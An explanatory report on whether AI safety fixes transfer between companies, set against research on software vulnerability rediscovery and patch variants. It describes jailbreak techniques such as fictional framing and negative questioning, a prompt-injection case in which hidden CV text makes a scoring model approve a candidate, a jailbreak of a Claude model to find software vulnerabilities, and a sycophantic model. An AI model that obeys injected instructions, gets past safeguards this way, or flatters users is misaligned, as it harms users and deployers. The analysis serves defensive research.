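# Do AI safety fixes carry over between companies, or are the same flaws rediscovered?

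## What counts as the same flaw, and what counts as a fix?

A safety fix is a change that stops an AI system from causing a harm its maker meant to prevent. For example, when a user finds a way to get forbidden instructions out of a chatbot, the company might retrain the model or block the request. Other companies' similarly built chatbots may have the same weakness, and it may return in the first company's next model. Computer security researchers have had the same worry for decades, and have measured how often different people independently find the same software flaw and how often a patched flaw returns in another form. Making comparable measurements for AI first requires defining when two flaws count as the same and when a flaw counts as fixed.

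Both developers and deployers can make a fix. A developer, such as OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek, trains an AI model. A deployer offers a model to users in a product, whether or not it trained the model. A bank that rents a model from OpenAI for the chat assistant on its website is only a deployer. OpenAI is both, because it runs ChatGPT on its own models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on AI risks, uses "developer" more broadly for anyone who designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which would include the bank.

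The best-known flaws are jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards (measures against misuse). For example, a pupil might get a homework assistant to give the answer to a sum it should only explain, by putting the question inside a story. A universal jailbreak is a single reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattacks, though each study sets its own threshold for "most". *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by Ben Hayum of the Washington think tank CNAS, uses the term more broadly, for added text that works on many requests, even across unrelated domains.

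In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, and the system follows them against its user's interest. David C gives an example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a model to score CVs, a candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model does so.

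Other failures happen without an attacker. Bengio and colleagues describe a model that calls a user's haiku lovely without mentioning that the poem doesn't follow the 5-7-5 syllable pattern. Researchers call this sycophancy, and training a model to win human approval can produce it.

Whether a behaviour is a flaw depends on what the developer intended. If a company wants to keep its system prompt (the standing instructions a chatbot receives before any user types) secret, it has a flaw if users can extract it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to prevent their extraction, so the same behaviour isn't a flaw there. This difference makes it hard to count flaws across companies.

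### Where a company can make a fix

A company can change the model itself through training. In adversarial training, for example, developers construct attacks, run them against the model and train it to handle them properly. They can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, or try to suppress knowledge the model already has. Only someone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can make such a change, and for most commercial products that means the developer. A developer that hosts its own model can push the update to everyone who uses it. As Bengio and colleagues point out, developers of open-weight models, which anyone may download, cannot guarantee that users will adopt an update, and companies that build on the downloaded weights inherit any flaws in them.

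A safety classifier is a separate model that screens requests, reasoning or answers and blocks the harmful ones, without changing the main model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released in June 2026, and got it to identify vulnerabilities in software. Anthropic trained an improved classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to an older model, but it also raises more false alarms on routine coding and debugging. Whoever runs the model controls the classifier, though a deployer that rents a model can add its own filter.

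The deployer also decides which tools the model can use, which files it can open, and which actions need a person's approval. For prompt injection, David C emphasizes limits of this kind most, enforced by ordinary software whatever the model outputs. One rule of thumb in the post is that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. A recruitment system built this way might still give the candidate with the hidden text a high score, but it could not send a job offer.

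Access rules limit who can use a model. A developer can check users' identities, restrict a model to chosen partners or withdraw it, and a government can require these restrictions. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small number of trusted partners. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both for every customer to comply. This blocked the jailbreak and every legitimate use of Fable 5 until the model returned on 1 July.

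Companies stack these layers so that one catches what another misses, an approach engineers call defence in depth. A fix can therefore leave the model itself unchanged. Fable 5's improved classifier now stops an answer that the model could presumably still give. The flaw is closed in the finished product, but it may still be open in another product that uses the same model without that classifier. "Fixed" therefore describes a whole system on a given date, and only sometimes a model.

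### How a flaw comes back

Suppose the maker of the homework assistant has trained it to refuse questions wrapped in stories. If a rival's assistant still answers them, that is recurrence across companies, and if somebody finds the rival's flaw without knowing of the earlier report, it is also a rediscovery. Next year's version of the original assistant may answer them too, because the company lost the correction when it trained a new model. Software engineers call the return of a fixed flaw in a later version of the same product a regression. The pupil may also get the answer by wrapping the question in a song instead of a story. This is a variant, a flaw that differs in detail from a known one but has the same underlying cause.

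The distinction between regressions, recurrences at rival companies and variants matters because they have different remedies. A company can catch a regression by rerunning its own old tests. Preventing recurrence at a rival depends on competitors telling each other about flaws and being willing to act. A variant gets through when the original fix was too narrow, even if the company keeps good records.

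The word "transfer" causes similar trouble because it can mean two things. Attack transfer means that an attack made for one system also works on another. Fix transfer means that a flaw in one system is closed because someone found or fixed it in another. Attack transfer is easier to study, perhaps partly because anyone with access to two chatbots can test it in an afternoon, but it is a poor guide to fix transfer. A jailbreak might work on every company's model on Monday and on none by Friday, if news of it spread. Or it might fail on a second model because the two companies trained their models differently, with no fix involved.

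An attack also hasn't transferred if a second model does the same thing without being tricked. After the Amazon report, Anthropic tested other models and found that several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, other public models could do so without a jailbreak. This is decent evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they lacked, but not that it works on other models. Those models also had no flaw to fix if their makers meant to allow such requests.

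### Five assistants and three answers

Software security has a working rule for deciding whether two flaws are the same. The CVE Program, an international catalogue, gives each publicly disclosed vulnerability an identifier so that people know they are discussing the same one. Under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a central consideration is whether two vulnerabilities are "independently fixable". Products that share the vulnerable code share an identifier, while products that fail in the same way through different code should each get their own. If this rule were applied to AI, a jailbreak that worked on ten chat products using the same model would count as one flaw, but one that worked on two models trained separately by different developers would count as two.

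The rules have a separate provision for products that are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functions or specification. If there is a secure way to use those functions or that specification, each vulnerable implementation gets its own identifier; otherwise, one identifier covers them all. Prompt injection could be counted either way. David C argues that current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and that developers may never remove the risk completely. That would make prompt injection one flaw across the whole industry. But the same post recommends product designs that limit the damage, and someone who accepts such a design as a secure way to use a model would count a separate flaw for every product that lacks it.

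Many jailbreaks might not enter the CVE catalogue. The CVE Program advises against counting the bypass of an inherently imperfect detection technique as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation has a specific defect. Safety classifiers are imperfect detectors, as their makers acknowledge. When a fix is incomplete, the organisation that assigns identifiers may issue a new one or keep the old one, so the number of recorded variants depends partly on who records them.

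An invented example shows how much the answer depends on how "the same flaw" is defined. Five companies each sell a homework assistant, and a pupil reports a jailbreak in assistant A. A tester tries the pupil's exact text on all five, then tries the same technique, fictional framing, in new words. Finally, the tester looks for the underlying cause, which is that each model has learned to refuse questions that look like homework but not to recognise a request for the answer in any other form.

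| Assistant | Exact text works | Technique works | Underlying cause present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | Yes | Yes |
| D | No | No | Yes |
| E | No | No | Yes |
| Recurrence rate | 20% | 60% | 100% |

All three rates are correct. There is also a fourth choice. The pupil found the jailbreak in A, so one might reasonably count recurrences only in the other four. The rates then become 0%, 50% and 100%.

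The exact-text figure is the easiest to measure and probably the least informative. David C warns against filters that block known bad phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways, and a count of known phrases has the same weakness. Counting causes has the opposite problem, because if companies build their models by similar methods, a broad enough description of the cause will fit all of them and the rate will reach 100% without any testing. The technique is usually the most useful level, since a tester can check it and it is close to what an attacker would carry from one product to the next. Someone still has to judge where one technique ends and another begins, for example whether a song is the same technique as a story.

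### What a fix-transfer rate would need

Measuring fix transfer requires the date of the first fix, a list of the other systems that were vulnerable on that date, and a later retest of each. The transfer rate is the share of those systems whose developers fixed the flaw because of the earlier finding or fix.

Suppose the maker of assistant A fixes the technique on 1 March, when B and C are also vulnerable. By 1 September B refuses and C still answers, so the fix carried over to at most one of the two, or 50%. Someone who tested only in September would see B, D and E refusing and might count three successes out of four, though D and E never had the problem. The rate also depends on how "the same flaw" is defined. If it means the same exact text, no other assistant was vulnerable on 1 March, so there is no rate to compute. If it means the same underlying cause, all four were vulnerable, and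 the rate is zero if none of their makers has dealt with that cause.

The "at most" is there because B's refusal has several possible explanations. B's maker may have read about A's fix, which would be fix transfer. The maker's own staff may have found the flaw independently, or a new model may happen to refuse for unrelated reasons. Researchers cannot distinguish these explanations from retests alone. They also need a record of why the company made the change, or at least a comparison with similar flaws that nobody had reported or fixed elsewhere.

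A language model can answer the same request differently on different tries, so one refusal in a retest is weak evidence of a fix. The tester needs to measure the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests the system answers when a given attack is used. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, proposes a standard report that would provide much of the information needed for a retest. It would record the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, the policies it violates and statistics on how often the bad output appears. The paper also observes that a flaw in one system is often present in another, and that many researchers who find a flaw tell only one developer or nobody. A report that reaches only one company can help date the first fix, but it doesn't show which other systems are vulnerable.

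Researchers can already do part of this for ordinary software. Lin, Hassan and Adams studied vulnerabilities that each affected several organisations' products, and found that the median time between the first patch and the last was 35 days, though it was sometimes more than a year. Even a published patch may not reach the systems that need it. In a study of cloud computing that Simge Tekin led at the University of Maryland, 78% of patchable vulnerabilities stayed exposed for more than 30 days, in many cases because an available fix had not been passed down the software supply chain.

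The nearest proposal for AI comes from Hayum at CNAS, who wants two US government bodies, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency, to collect newly reported jailbreaks, reproduce each one with its variants, and test it on models across the industry. Hayum's aim is to judge how severe a jailbreak is, but the same tests would also produce the missing list of vulnerable systems. Repeating them some months later would show which companies had fixed the flaw.

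## How often do separate people find the same software flaw?

The case for hunting software flaws depends partly on how often separate people find the same ones. A patch prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw and used it. Announcing the patch may also cause harm, because attackers learn where to look for the flaw on computers that haven't been patched yet.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that it happens often enough. Imagine a well-meaning researcher who is the first to find a flaw. Disclosing it leads to some public exploitation, since many users patch slowly. Staying quiet leads to no damage unless an attacker finds the flaw too. In that case a few attackers exploit it privately for a while, somebody eventually notices, and the public exploitation follows anyway. If *p* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, disclosure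 reduces the expected damage only when

*p* × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

If a flaw has a 10% chance of being rediscovered, disclosing it reduces total damage only if private exploitation would do more than nine times as much damage as public exploitation. Rescorla thought private exploitation probably did less damage than public exploitation, because few attackers know about the flaw at that stage and heavy use would expose it.

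To estimate *p*, Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order. The chance of finding any particular flaw is then no higher than the share of the program's flaws that anyone ever finds, which is tiny if the program has very many flaws. If flaws were running out, discoveries should fall over time, but a public database showed no clear decline for any of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0. Under the interpretation most favourable to flaw hunting, flaws had a half-life of about two and a half years. Rescorla argues that even if attackers would find every flaw eventually, damage in several years' time is preferable to damage now. He concedes that the data were poor and that people do sometimes rediscover flaws, probably the obvious ones.

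Rescorla noted an exception to this argument for companies that can fix a flaw without disclosing it. An AI developer that hosts its own model can do this because it can update every user at once. If it does announce the fix, the danger is mainly to users of other companies' models, where the same attack may still work.

In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), Ozment replied by counting actual rediscoveries. Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 sometimes credited several people with reporting the same flaw, and Ozment used the reporters' write-ups and emails to check that they had worked separately. Of the 182 flaws with a credited reporter, 14 (7.7%) had two or three independent reporters. This is probably an undercount, because Microsoft may not have credited everyone who reported a flaw later. It also usually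 released a patch within three months, after which people had little reason to report the flaw again.

Fourteen cases are few, but they are enough to reject a rediscovery rate near zero. They don't settle the argument about disclosure. At a rate of 7.7%, private exploitation would still have to be about twelve times as damaging as public exploitation for disclosure to reduce total harm. That rate may be an underestimate, because an attacker may have years to find a flaw and Ozment could only observe the months before a patch.

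### Counting duplicate reports

Twelve years later, Herr, Schneier and Morris made a similar count with far more data in *Taking Stock* (2017). They collected records of flaws in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the web uses. They kept only flaws rated high or critical in severity, except for OpenSSL, where they also included medium. A flaw counted as rediscovered if the records credited two parties with finding it separately, or if staff had merged one party's report into another's. A flaw with ten duplicate reports counted once.

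| Software | Period | Flaws | Found more than once | Rediscovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Two thirds of the flaws come from Chrome, so the overall rate mostly reflects that one browser. The OpenSSL rate is almost certainly too low. In 2014, a Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon separately found Heartbleed, a serious flaw that had been in OpenSSL's code for years, within days of each other. OpenSSL's records list only the Google researcher, so Heartbleed isn't one of the two duplicates.

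In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The Android figure is rough because its dates give only the month, and just 20 of the 77 rediscoveries fell in the same month as the original report. Some of this clustering is probably an artifact of the records, which miss most late rediscoveries because people rarely report a flaw once its patch is public.

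These are revised figures. *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* (Herr and Schneier, July 2017) summarised the first version, which covered more than 4,300 flaws and put the rediscovery rate at 15% to 20% within a year. For Chrome, the researchers had relied on the "duplicate" label in the public bug tracker, but many of those duplicates came from one person reporting twice or from ClusterFuzz, Google's automated testing system, which feeds the browser junk input and reports the crashes. In the October revision, they checked the Chrome duplicates by hand, required reports from two different parties, and kept only flaws in the stable releases that most people use. ClusterFuzz could still count as one of the two parties if an outsider had found the same flaw. The rates for Chrome and Firefox each fell by about three percentage points.

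In their revision, Herr and colleagues also dropped a thought experiment about the US National Security Agency. They had suggested in the July version that up to a third of the zero-days (flaws with no public patch) detected in use each year might be flaws the agency had kept secret and other people had rediscovered. They acknowledged in the revision that nobody outside government knows enough about such a stockpile to apply their rediscovery rates to it.

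### Flaws kept secret

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used data from something closer to such a stockpile. A private research group provided information on just over 200 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. The group's members were active in the "gray and white markets" for exploits, according to Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*. Ablon and Bogart looked for any of the group's flaws that an outsider had later found and published.

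Over the full 14 years, outsiders published about 40% of the flaws. But an organisation with a stockpile would regularly throw out flaws that had become public, so the researchers divided the period into intervals, removed the published flaws after each one, and calculated the share of the remaining stock that outsiders published in the next. The median share was 5.76% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. The yearly figures varied widely, with a standard deviation of 6.79 percentage points.

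The RAND rate is less than half of the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*, but the two measure different things. Herr and colleagues measured how often a second party reported a flaw that had already been reported to the software's maker, while Ablon and Bogart looked at flaws that a skilled group had kept to itself and measured how often other people publicly disclosed them. The private group wanted flaws it could exploit and may have found them by methods that public bug hunters seldom use, whereas public reports probably include more flaws that are easy to spot. The RAND count also leaves out anyone who found one of the group's flaws and kept it secret, such as a foreign intelligence service.

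Herr and colleagues rejected RAND's figures as general estimates because full dates existed for only about 127 of the flaws and nobody else could inspect the data. Those objections are fair, but their own figures are also incomplete, in a different way, because they include only the discoveries that people chose to report. A government deciding whether to keep a flaw secret should probably give more weight to RAND's rate, while a company deciding how fast to patch a reported flaw should probably give more weight to the rate from Herr and colleagues.

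### Easy flaws and hidden ones

*The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) has the largest of these datasets, with 25,358 reports for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and 6,066 for Firefox. Both projects run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. In stable releases, people had rediscovered 8.63% of Chromium's flaws and 9.27% of Firefox's. In development releases, which mostly testers use, the rates were 4.26% and 12.37%.

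Atefi and colleagues concluded that flaws are easier to find in Chromium's development releases than in its stable ones, even though the rediscovery rate was higher in stable releases. Nearly 1,300 outside reporters had found flaws in stable releases, compared with about 200 in development releases, and patches took an average of 81 days for stable releases and 12 for development releases. If the flaws were equally easy to find, the stable rate should have been even higher, because many more people had much longer to look. A rediscovery rate therefore depends on how many people are looking and for how long, as well as on the flaw itself.

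The chance that somebody rediscovers a flaw drops steeply in the first few days after the original report, then levels off into a long tail. Atefi and colleagues infer that people find a limited pool of flaws quickly, while others may stay hidden for a long time. If so, Rescorla was wrong to assume that people find flaws in random order, though his scepticism may still be right about the hidden ones. The easily found flaws are urgent to fix because someone else will probably find them soon.

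### What overlap can and can't reveal

A flaw that each person is unlikely to find becomes much more likely to be found when many people examine the program. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person has a 2% chance of finding a certain flaw and so a 98% chance of missing it. If ten people work independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so the chance that at least one finds it is about 18%. In general, if *n* people work independently and each has a chance *q* of finding the flaw, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

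The formula assumes that the next person's chance of finding a flaw is the same whether or not the previous person found it. This is false if some flaws are harder to find than others. In the last column below, half of the flaws are easy, and each person has a 4% chance of finding any one of them. Nobody can find the other half, so the average chance per person is still 2%.

| People looking | Chance someone finds it, all flaws alike | Chance for a flaw picked at random, half easy and half hidden |
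|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 50 | 64% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 50% |

With ten people, the difference is barely noticeable. With 200, the simple formula predicts that the crowd will find nearly every flaw, but half remain unfound. If everyone ran the same tool and got the same results, the chance of finding a given flaw would stay at 2% no matter how many people joined in.

Researchers can also use the overlap between two teams' findings to estimate the total number of flaws, much as ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose team A finds 40 flaws, team B finds 30, and 12 are on both lists. B found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If B was as likely to find A's flaws as any others, its 30 flaws are about 30% of all the flaws in the program, so the total is about 100. The teams have found 58 between them, which leaves roughly 42 undiscovered.

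This estimate is also reliable only if the teams' finds are independent. Suppose the program has 100 flaws, but the teams use similar tools and 24 of their finds overlap. The estimate falls to 50, and the teams believe only four flaws are left when there are 54. If they instead search different parts of the program and share only four finds, the estimate rises to 300.

Some influences make bug hunters more likely to find the same flaws than if they searched independently, and others make them less likely to. Ozment listed several reasons for more overlap, including shared tools and the discovery of a new type of flaw or a new place to look. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in the graphics libraries of various operating systems. Herr and colleagues add that people search where well-known researchers have recently had success. However, Atefi and colleagues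 found that outside bug hunters and the browsers' internal teams reported significantly different types of flaws, which would reduce the overlap between them.

Nearly all of these measurements concern two people finding the same flaw in the same code. The question about AI developers is closer to asking how often separate companies make the same mistake in their own code. Rescorla came across a case where Internet Explorer and KDE, a desktop system for Linux, both failed to make the same check on security certificates. Such cases seemed rare enough to treat as experimental error.

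### When the finders use the same AI models

People now find many software flaws with the help of language models. CyberScoop reports that a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributed 1,061 flaws to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of 2026. No study as large as *Taking Stock* has measured how often these discoveries overlap, but the people who receive the reports have begun to describe duplicates.

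Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at Red Hat, wrote in April that several independent groups using language models had reported the same issue during its embargo, when maintainers keep a flaw private while they prepare a fix. In May Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, estimated that "maybe a third" of valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, arrive more than once, though this was a developer's impression rather than a count. Another participant had seen little evidence of duplicates after sending about a dozen reports to one major project, none of which anyone called a duplicate. This is fairly weak evidence, since the first person to report a flaw may never hear about the second.

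If Bagnall's estimate of a third is roughly right, overlap is well above the 2017 figure of 12.7%, although Samba is different software and his estimate isn't limited to severe flaws. There are two likely explanations. Cheap AI tools may have added more finders, which raises the chance of a duplicate even if they all work independently. Or the finders may have become more alike, because people who put similar questions to the same model tend to get similar answers. Maintainers could start to distinguish these explanations by recording which model each reporter used. If the finders have become more alike, overlap is a worse guide to how many flaws remain, as with the two teams that shared tools.

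Either way, there is a stronger case for fixing flaws quickly. With a *p* of one third, Rescorla's inequality requires private exploitation to be only twice as damaging as public exploitation. Attackers can also use the same models as everyone else. So far there is no sign of a surge in attacks on these flaws. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 in VulnCheck's count, or 1.3%, which matches the rate for all flaws in the same period.

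According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*, the Linux kernel's private security list went from two or three reports a week to five to ten a day in the two years to March 2026. Linux creator Linus Torvalds argued that flaws found by AI are "pretty much by definition not secret". In their documentation, kernel developers now tell people to treat these flaws as public and report them straight to the relevant maintainers.

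Duplicates are useful to maintainers with too many reports to read. The participant who doubted that they were common also thought that any duplicates would help show which flaws to fix first. Bagnall's experience with Samba gives this some support, because the valid reports often repeat one another while the invalid ones have so far all been wrong in different ways. A second report of the same flaw is therefore a reason to think it is real.

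## How often does a patched software flaw return in another form?

A patch can stop the reported attack and still leave the underlying mistake in place. For example, attackers exploited an iPhone flaw in 2021, and Apple fixed it by checking that a certain size was below a maximum. Apple didn't check for a minimum, and in 2022 attackers were exploiting a variant.

Security teams try to prevent this through variant analysis. After finding one flaw, they look for others with the same cause and fix them together. At Google's Project Zero, which studies zero-days, the team first establishes what mistake made the attack possible and how it got into the program (Stone, 2022). It then searches the rest of the code for the same pattern and tries to work out why automated testing missed it. It also checks whether the patch fixes the cause or only stops the one attack that people have seen. Stone, a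 researcher on the team, encourages companies to show a planned fix to whoever reported the flaw, who can check whether it is too narrow before it is released.

In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, Stone says a good patch is both correct, meaning nobody can exploit the flaw any longer, and comprehensive, meaning it covers every place that needs it, including the variants. If the homework assistant's maker trains it to refuse questions wrapped in stories, the fix isn't correct if the assistant still answers some of them, and it isn't comprehensive if the assistant answers questions wrapped in songs. Stone acknowledges that thoroughness and speed can conflict, since users remain exposed while the company looks for variants.

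### Google's counts

For several years Google has reviewed the zero-days that attackers were caught using, and in some reviews it counted how many were variants of known flaws. Stone gives the figures for 2020 and early 2022, and Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives those for all of 2022.

| Period | Zero-days detected in use | Variants of earlier flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24 | 6 | 25% |
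| 1 January to 15 June 2022 | 18 | at least 9 | 50% |
| All of 2022 | 41 | 17 | 41% |

The last two rows overlap, since all nine variants from early 2022 are among the 17. Google counts regressions as variants. Eight of the 17 were variants of flaws that attackers had already exploited as zero-days in 2020 or 2021. Defenders knew those earlier flaws were useful to attackers but still didn't fix related flaws in time.

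Google appears to have stopped publishing a variant count after 2022. Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024) counted 97 zero-days for 2023 in *We’re All in this Together*, and Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 for 2025 in *Look What You Made Us Patch*. Neither review includes a figure for variants, so it is unclear whether the share has risen or fallen since 2022.

Even the 2022 share is uncertain. When Google combined its records with those of Mandiant, a security firm it owns, its total for that year rose from 41 zero-days to 62. If the 62 include the original 41, the share could be anywhere from 27%, if none of the additions was a variant, to 61%, if all of them were.

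The apparent increase between 2020 and 2022 is also hard to interpret. Google suggested that attackers might be using more variants or that companies might be patching less thoroughly, but also that defenders might have become better at detecting attacks that use variants and linking them to earlier flaws. With samples this small, the difference could also be due to chance. Stone included one Firefox flaw in the 2020 count because Mozilla had listed it as exploited, but doubted that anyone had managed to exploit it. Without that flaw, the count would be five of 23, or 22%.

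These are shares of exploited zero-days, not of patches, so they don't show how often a patch fails. In a hypothetical year, companies patch 2,000 flaws. Attackers later exploit 40 zero-days, including 16 that are each a variant of a different patched flaw. Variants then make up 40% of the zero-days, but only 0.8% of the patches (16 of 2,000) led to an exploited variant. The proportion of inadequate patches could be much higher than 0.8%, because attackers don't exploit every variant and defenders don't detect every attack. To measure it, researchers would need to test a random sample of patches for variants, whereas Google started with detected attacks.

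The counts are better evidence about attackers than about patches. Attackers who need a new zero-day can often exploit an old kind of mistake. Stone supports variant analysis on the grounds that it forces them to look for a new kind.

### Patches that were too narrow

Two attacks on Windows show how the cause of a flaw can outlast a patch. The earlier attack used CVE-2021-40444, a flaw that let a malicious Office document load outside web content through MSHTML, a browser engine built into Windows, and run the attacker's code. According to Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks that exploit the MSHTML CVE-2021-40444 vulnerability* (2021), the first known attempt came on 18 August 2021, and the company saw fewer than ten attacks that month. It published a warning and a partial workaround on 7 September. A sample of the attack became public the next day, and attempts rose within 24 hours. Microsoft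 patched the flaw in that month's security updates.

On 30 May 2022, Microsoft announced CVE-2022-30190, a flaw that researchers had nicknamed Follina. Microsoft (2022) explained that an application such as Word could open a Windows troubleshooting tool through a special kind of link, and that an attacker could use this to run code. The company released a fix on 14 June, then found another variant and fixed it by 12 July. *CVE-2022-30190*, an article from the security company Tenable, mentions reports that a research group had told Microsoft about Follina in April and that Microsoft had dismissed it.

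Stone lists Follina as a variant of the 2021 flaw. The attacks went through different parts of Windows, and Microsoft could fix each without fixing the other, so separate CVE numbers make sense. In both attacks, an Office document could use a link to make a part of Windows run an attacker's code. Someone who described the cause more narrowly might call the two flaws unrelated, and Google's count would fall by one.

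Microsoft did have broader defences. In 2021 it recommended a setting that stops Office from starting other programs, which blocked the attacks seen that year. It also listed an alert for suspicious behaviour by an Office application as a possible sign of the attack, and did the same for Follina in 2022. Such a general alert can stay useful when attackers switch to a variant, but Microsoft warned that unrelated activity could also trigger it.

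Some patches fail even against the attack they were written for. In September 2019, Microsoft patched a flaw in JScript, an old scripting engine in Internet Explorer, but a demonstration of the flaw still worked after the patch. A second patch in November fixed the original flaw and a variant. By January 2020, attackers were exploiting another variant, the fourth such flaw exploited in about two years, and Microsoft patched another in April. In all of them, the engine's memory manager failed to track certain variables. Google attributed the attacks using the four exploited flaws to a single attacker, who used the same method each time.

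Fixing an incomplete patch can also create a new problem. In February 2020, a Project Zero researcher noticed that Chrome's patch for a flaw in its JavaScript engine had missed some of the ways to trigger it. An attacker could have made the old attack work again by changing only a couple of lines. Chrome's developers wrote a more cautious patch, which introduced another security flaw.

### A patch that came undone

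A flaw in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari browser, returned after developers fixed it in February 2013 (Stone, 2022). WebKit could release a piece of memory while another part of the program was still using it, which gave attackers an opening. Developers fixed this by making the program keep count of what was still using the memory. The original report described only one way to trigger the flaw, but they applied the fix to all of them and added a test and some extra protections. Better variant analysis, the search for other ways to trigger a flaw, would therefore not have prevented its return.

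In December 2016, a developer reorganising the code removed the count from one of those routes. A clean-up in October had probably made it look unnecessary. The October change touched 40 files and the December change 95, and Stone doubts that any reviewer could have followed the security consequences of every edit. The flaw remained in WebKit for five years, until Apple fixed it as a zero-day in January 2022. Attackers were already exploiting it by then, and nobody knows for how long.

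Rerunning the 2013 test would not have caught this regression. When Stone tried it on the vulnerable version of WebKit, the program didn't crash. The developers had fixed every route to the flaw, but their test covered only the one in the original report. That route still had its extra protections, and the flaw had returned through another.

Spending longer on each patch can prevent incomplete fixes, but it can't prevent regressions like the WebKit flaw, where later changes undid a good patch. Google's list of 17 variants for 2022 marks two as regressions, the WebKit flaw and a Windows flaw called PetitPotam. The list doesn't show how common regressions are overall, because it includes a returned flaw only if attackers use it and somebody notices.

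### One repair, many products

Companies often build products from the same components, so a repair can exist long before every product has it. In 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in libwebp, a library that many programs use to display images in the WebP format. Stone and colleagues report that it affected Chrome, Safari, Android and Firefox. After the library was repaired, each product remained vulnerable until its maker included the repair in an update and users installed it. Google and Apple had published the flaw under separate CVE numbers. Stone and colleagues concluded "with high confidence" that the two entries described the same bug, which means a count of CVE numbers would include it twice.

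This last step can take many months on Android phones. In July 2022, a researcher told Android's security team about a flaw in the software for Arm's Mali graphics chips, which many phones use. The team labelled it "Won't Fix" because it affected only certain devices, and referred it to Arm. Arm released a fix in October, and in November Google discovered that attackers were exploiting the flaw. According to Google, Android didn't fix it until April 2023, six months after Arm had. Arm's patch for another Mali flaw took 17 months to appear in Android's security bulletin, even though people knew from the start that attackers were using the flaw. Both delays are far longer than the median of 35 days that Lin, Hassan and Adams found between the first and last patches for a shared vulnerability.

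Repairs can be slow to spread even within one company. Beer (2022), writing for Google's Project Zero, warned that Arm had fixed a group of Mali flaws but that phones from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and others, including Google's own Pixel, were still vulnerable.

Sometimes companies downstream don't copy a fix because they don't realise that they need it. Developers of the Linux kernel, on which Android is built, had fixed two flaws that attackers later exploited on Android phones. The developers did not normally assign CVE numbers to their fixes and had not done so for these two, and nobody had identified the flaws as security problems that Android needed to patch.

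By 2000, Apple and Microsoft had each taken a copy of Adobe's font software and begun developing it separately, so neither could simply install the other's patches. In November 2014, a researcher reported that one operation in Microsoft's version mishandled negative numbers, which let a malicious font read and change memory it shouldn't have reached. Microsoft fixed this in 2015. In 2020, attackers were exploiting a very similar mistake in a different operation in Apple's version.

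This is probably the closest software parallel to two AI developers training separate models with similar methods. Apple would have had to notice Microsoft's fix, suspect that its own code had a related flaw, and write a separate repair. Stone isn't sure anyone could have expected this of Apple under the disclosure practices of the time, but has little doubt that studying Microsoft's flaw would have helped attackers find Apple's.

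## Does a jailbreak that works on one company's model work on others?

Many jailbreaks work on several companies' models with little or no change to the wording, even though AI developers usually train their models separately. This is more surprising than the similar mistakes Apple and Microsoft made, because those two companies started from the same font software.

*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a public notice from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, describes two jailbreaks that worked across several companies' services. The center practises coordinated disclosure, which means it privately tells every company that has to fix a flaw and publishes after an agreed delay. The first jailbreak used fictional framing and affected eight services: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and Mistral. The second used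 a kind of negative questioning and affected all of these except Meta AI. Nearly identical wording worked on every affected service, and the center took this as a sign of a systemic weakness.

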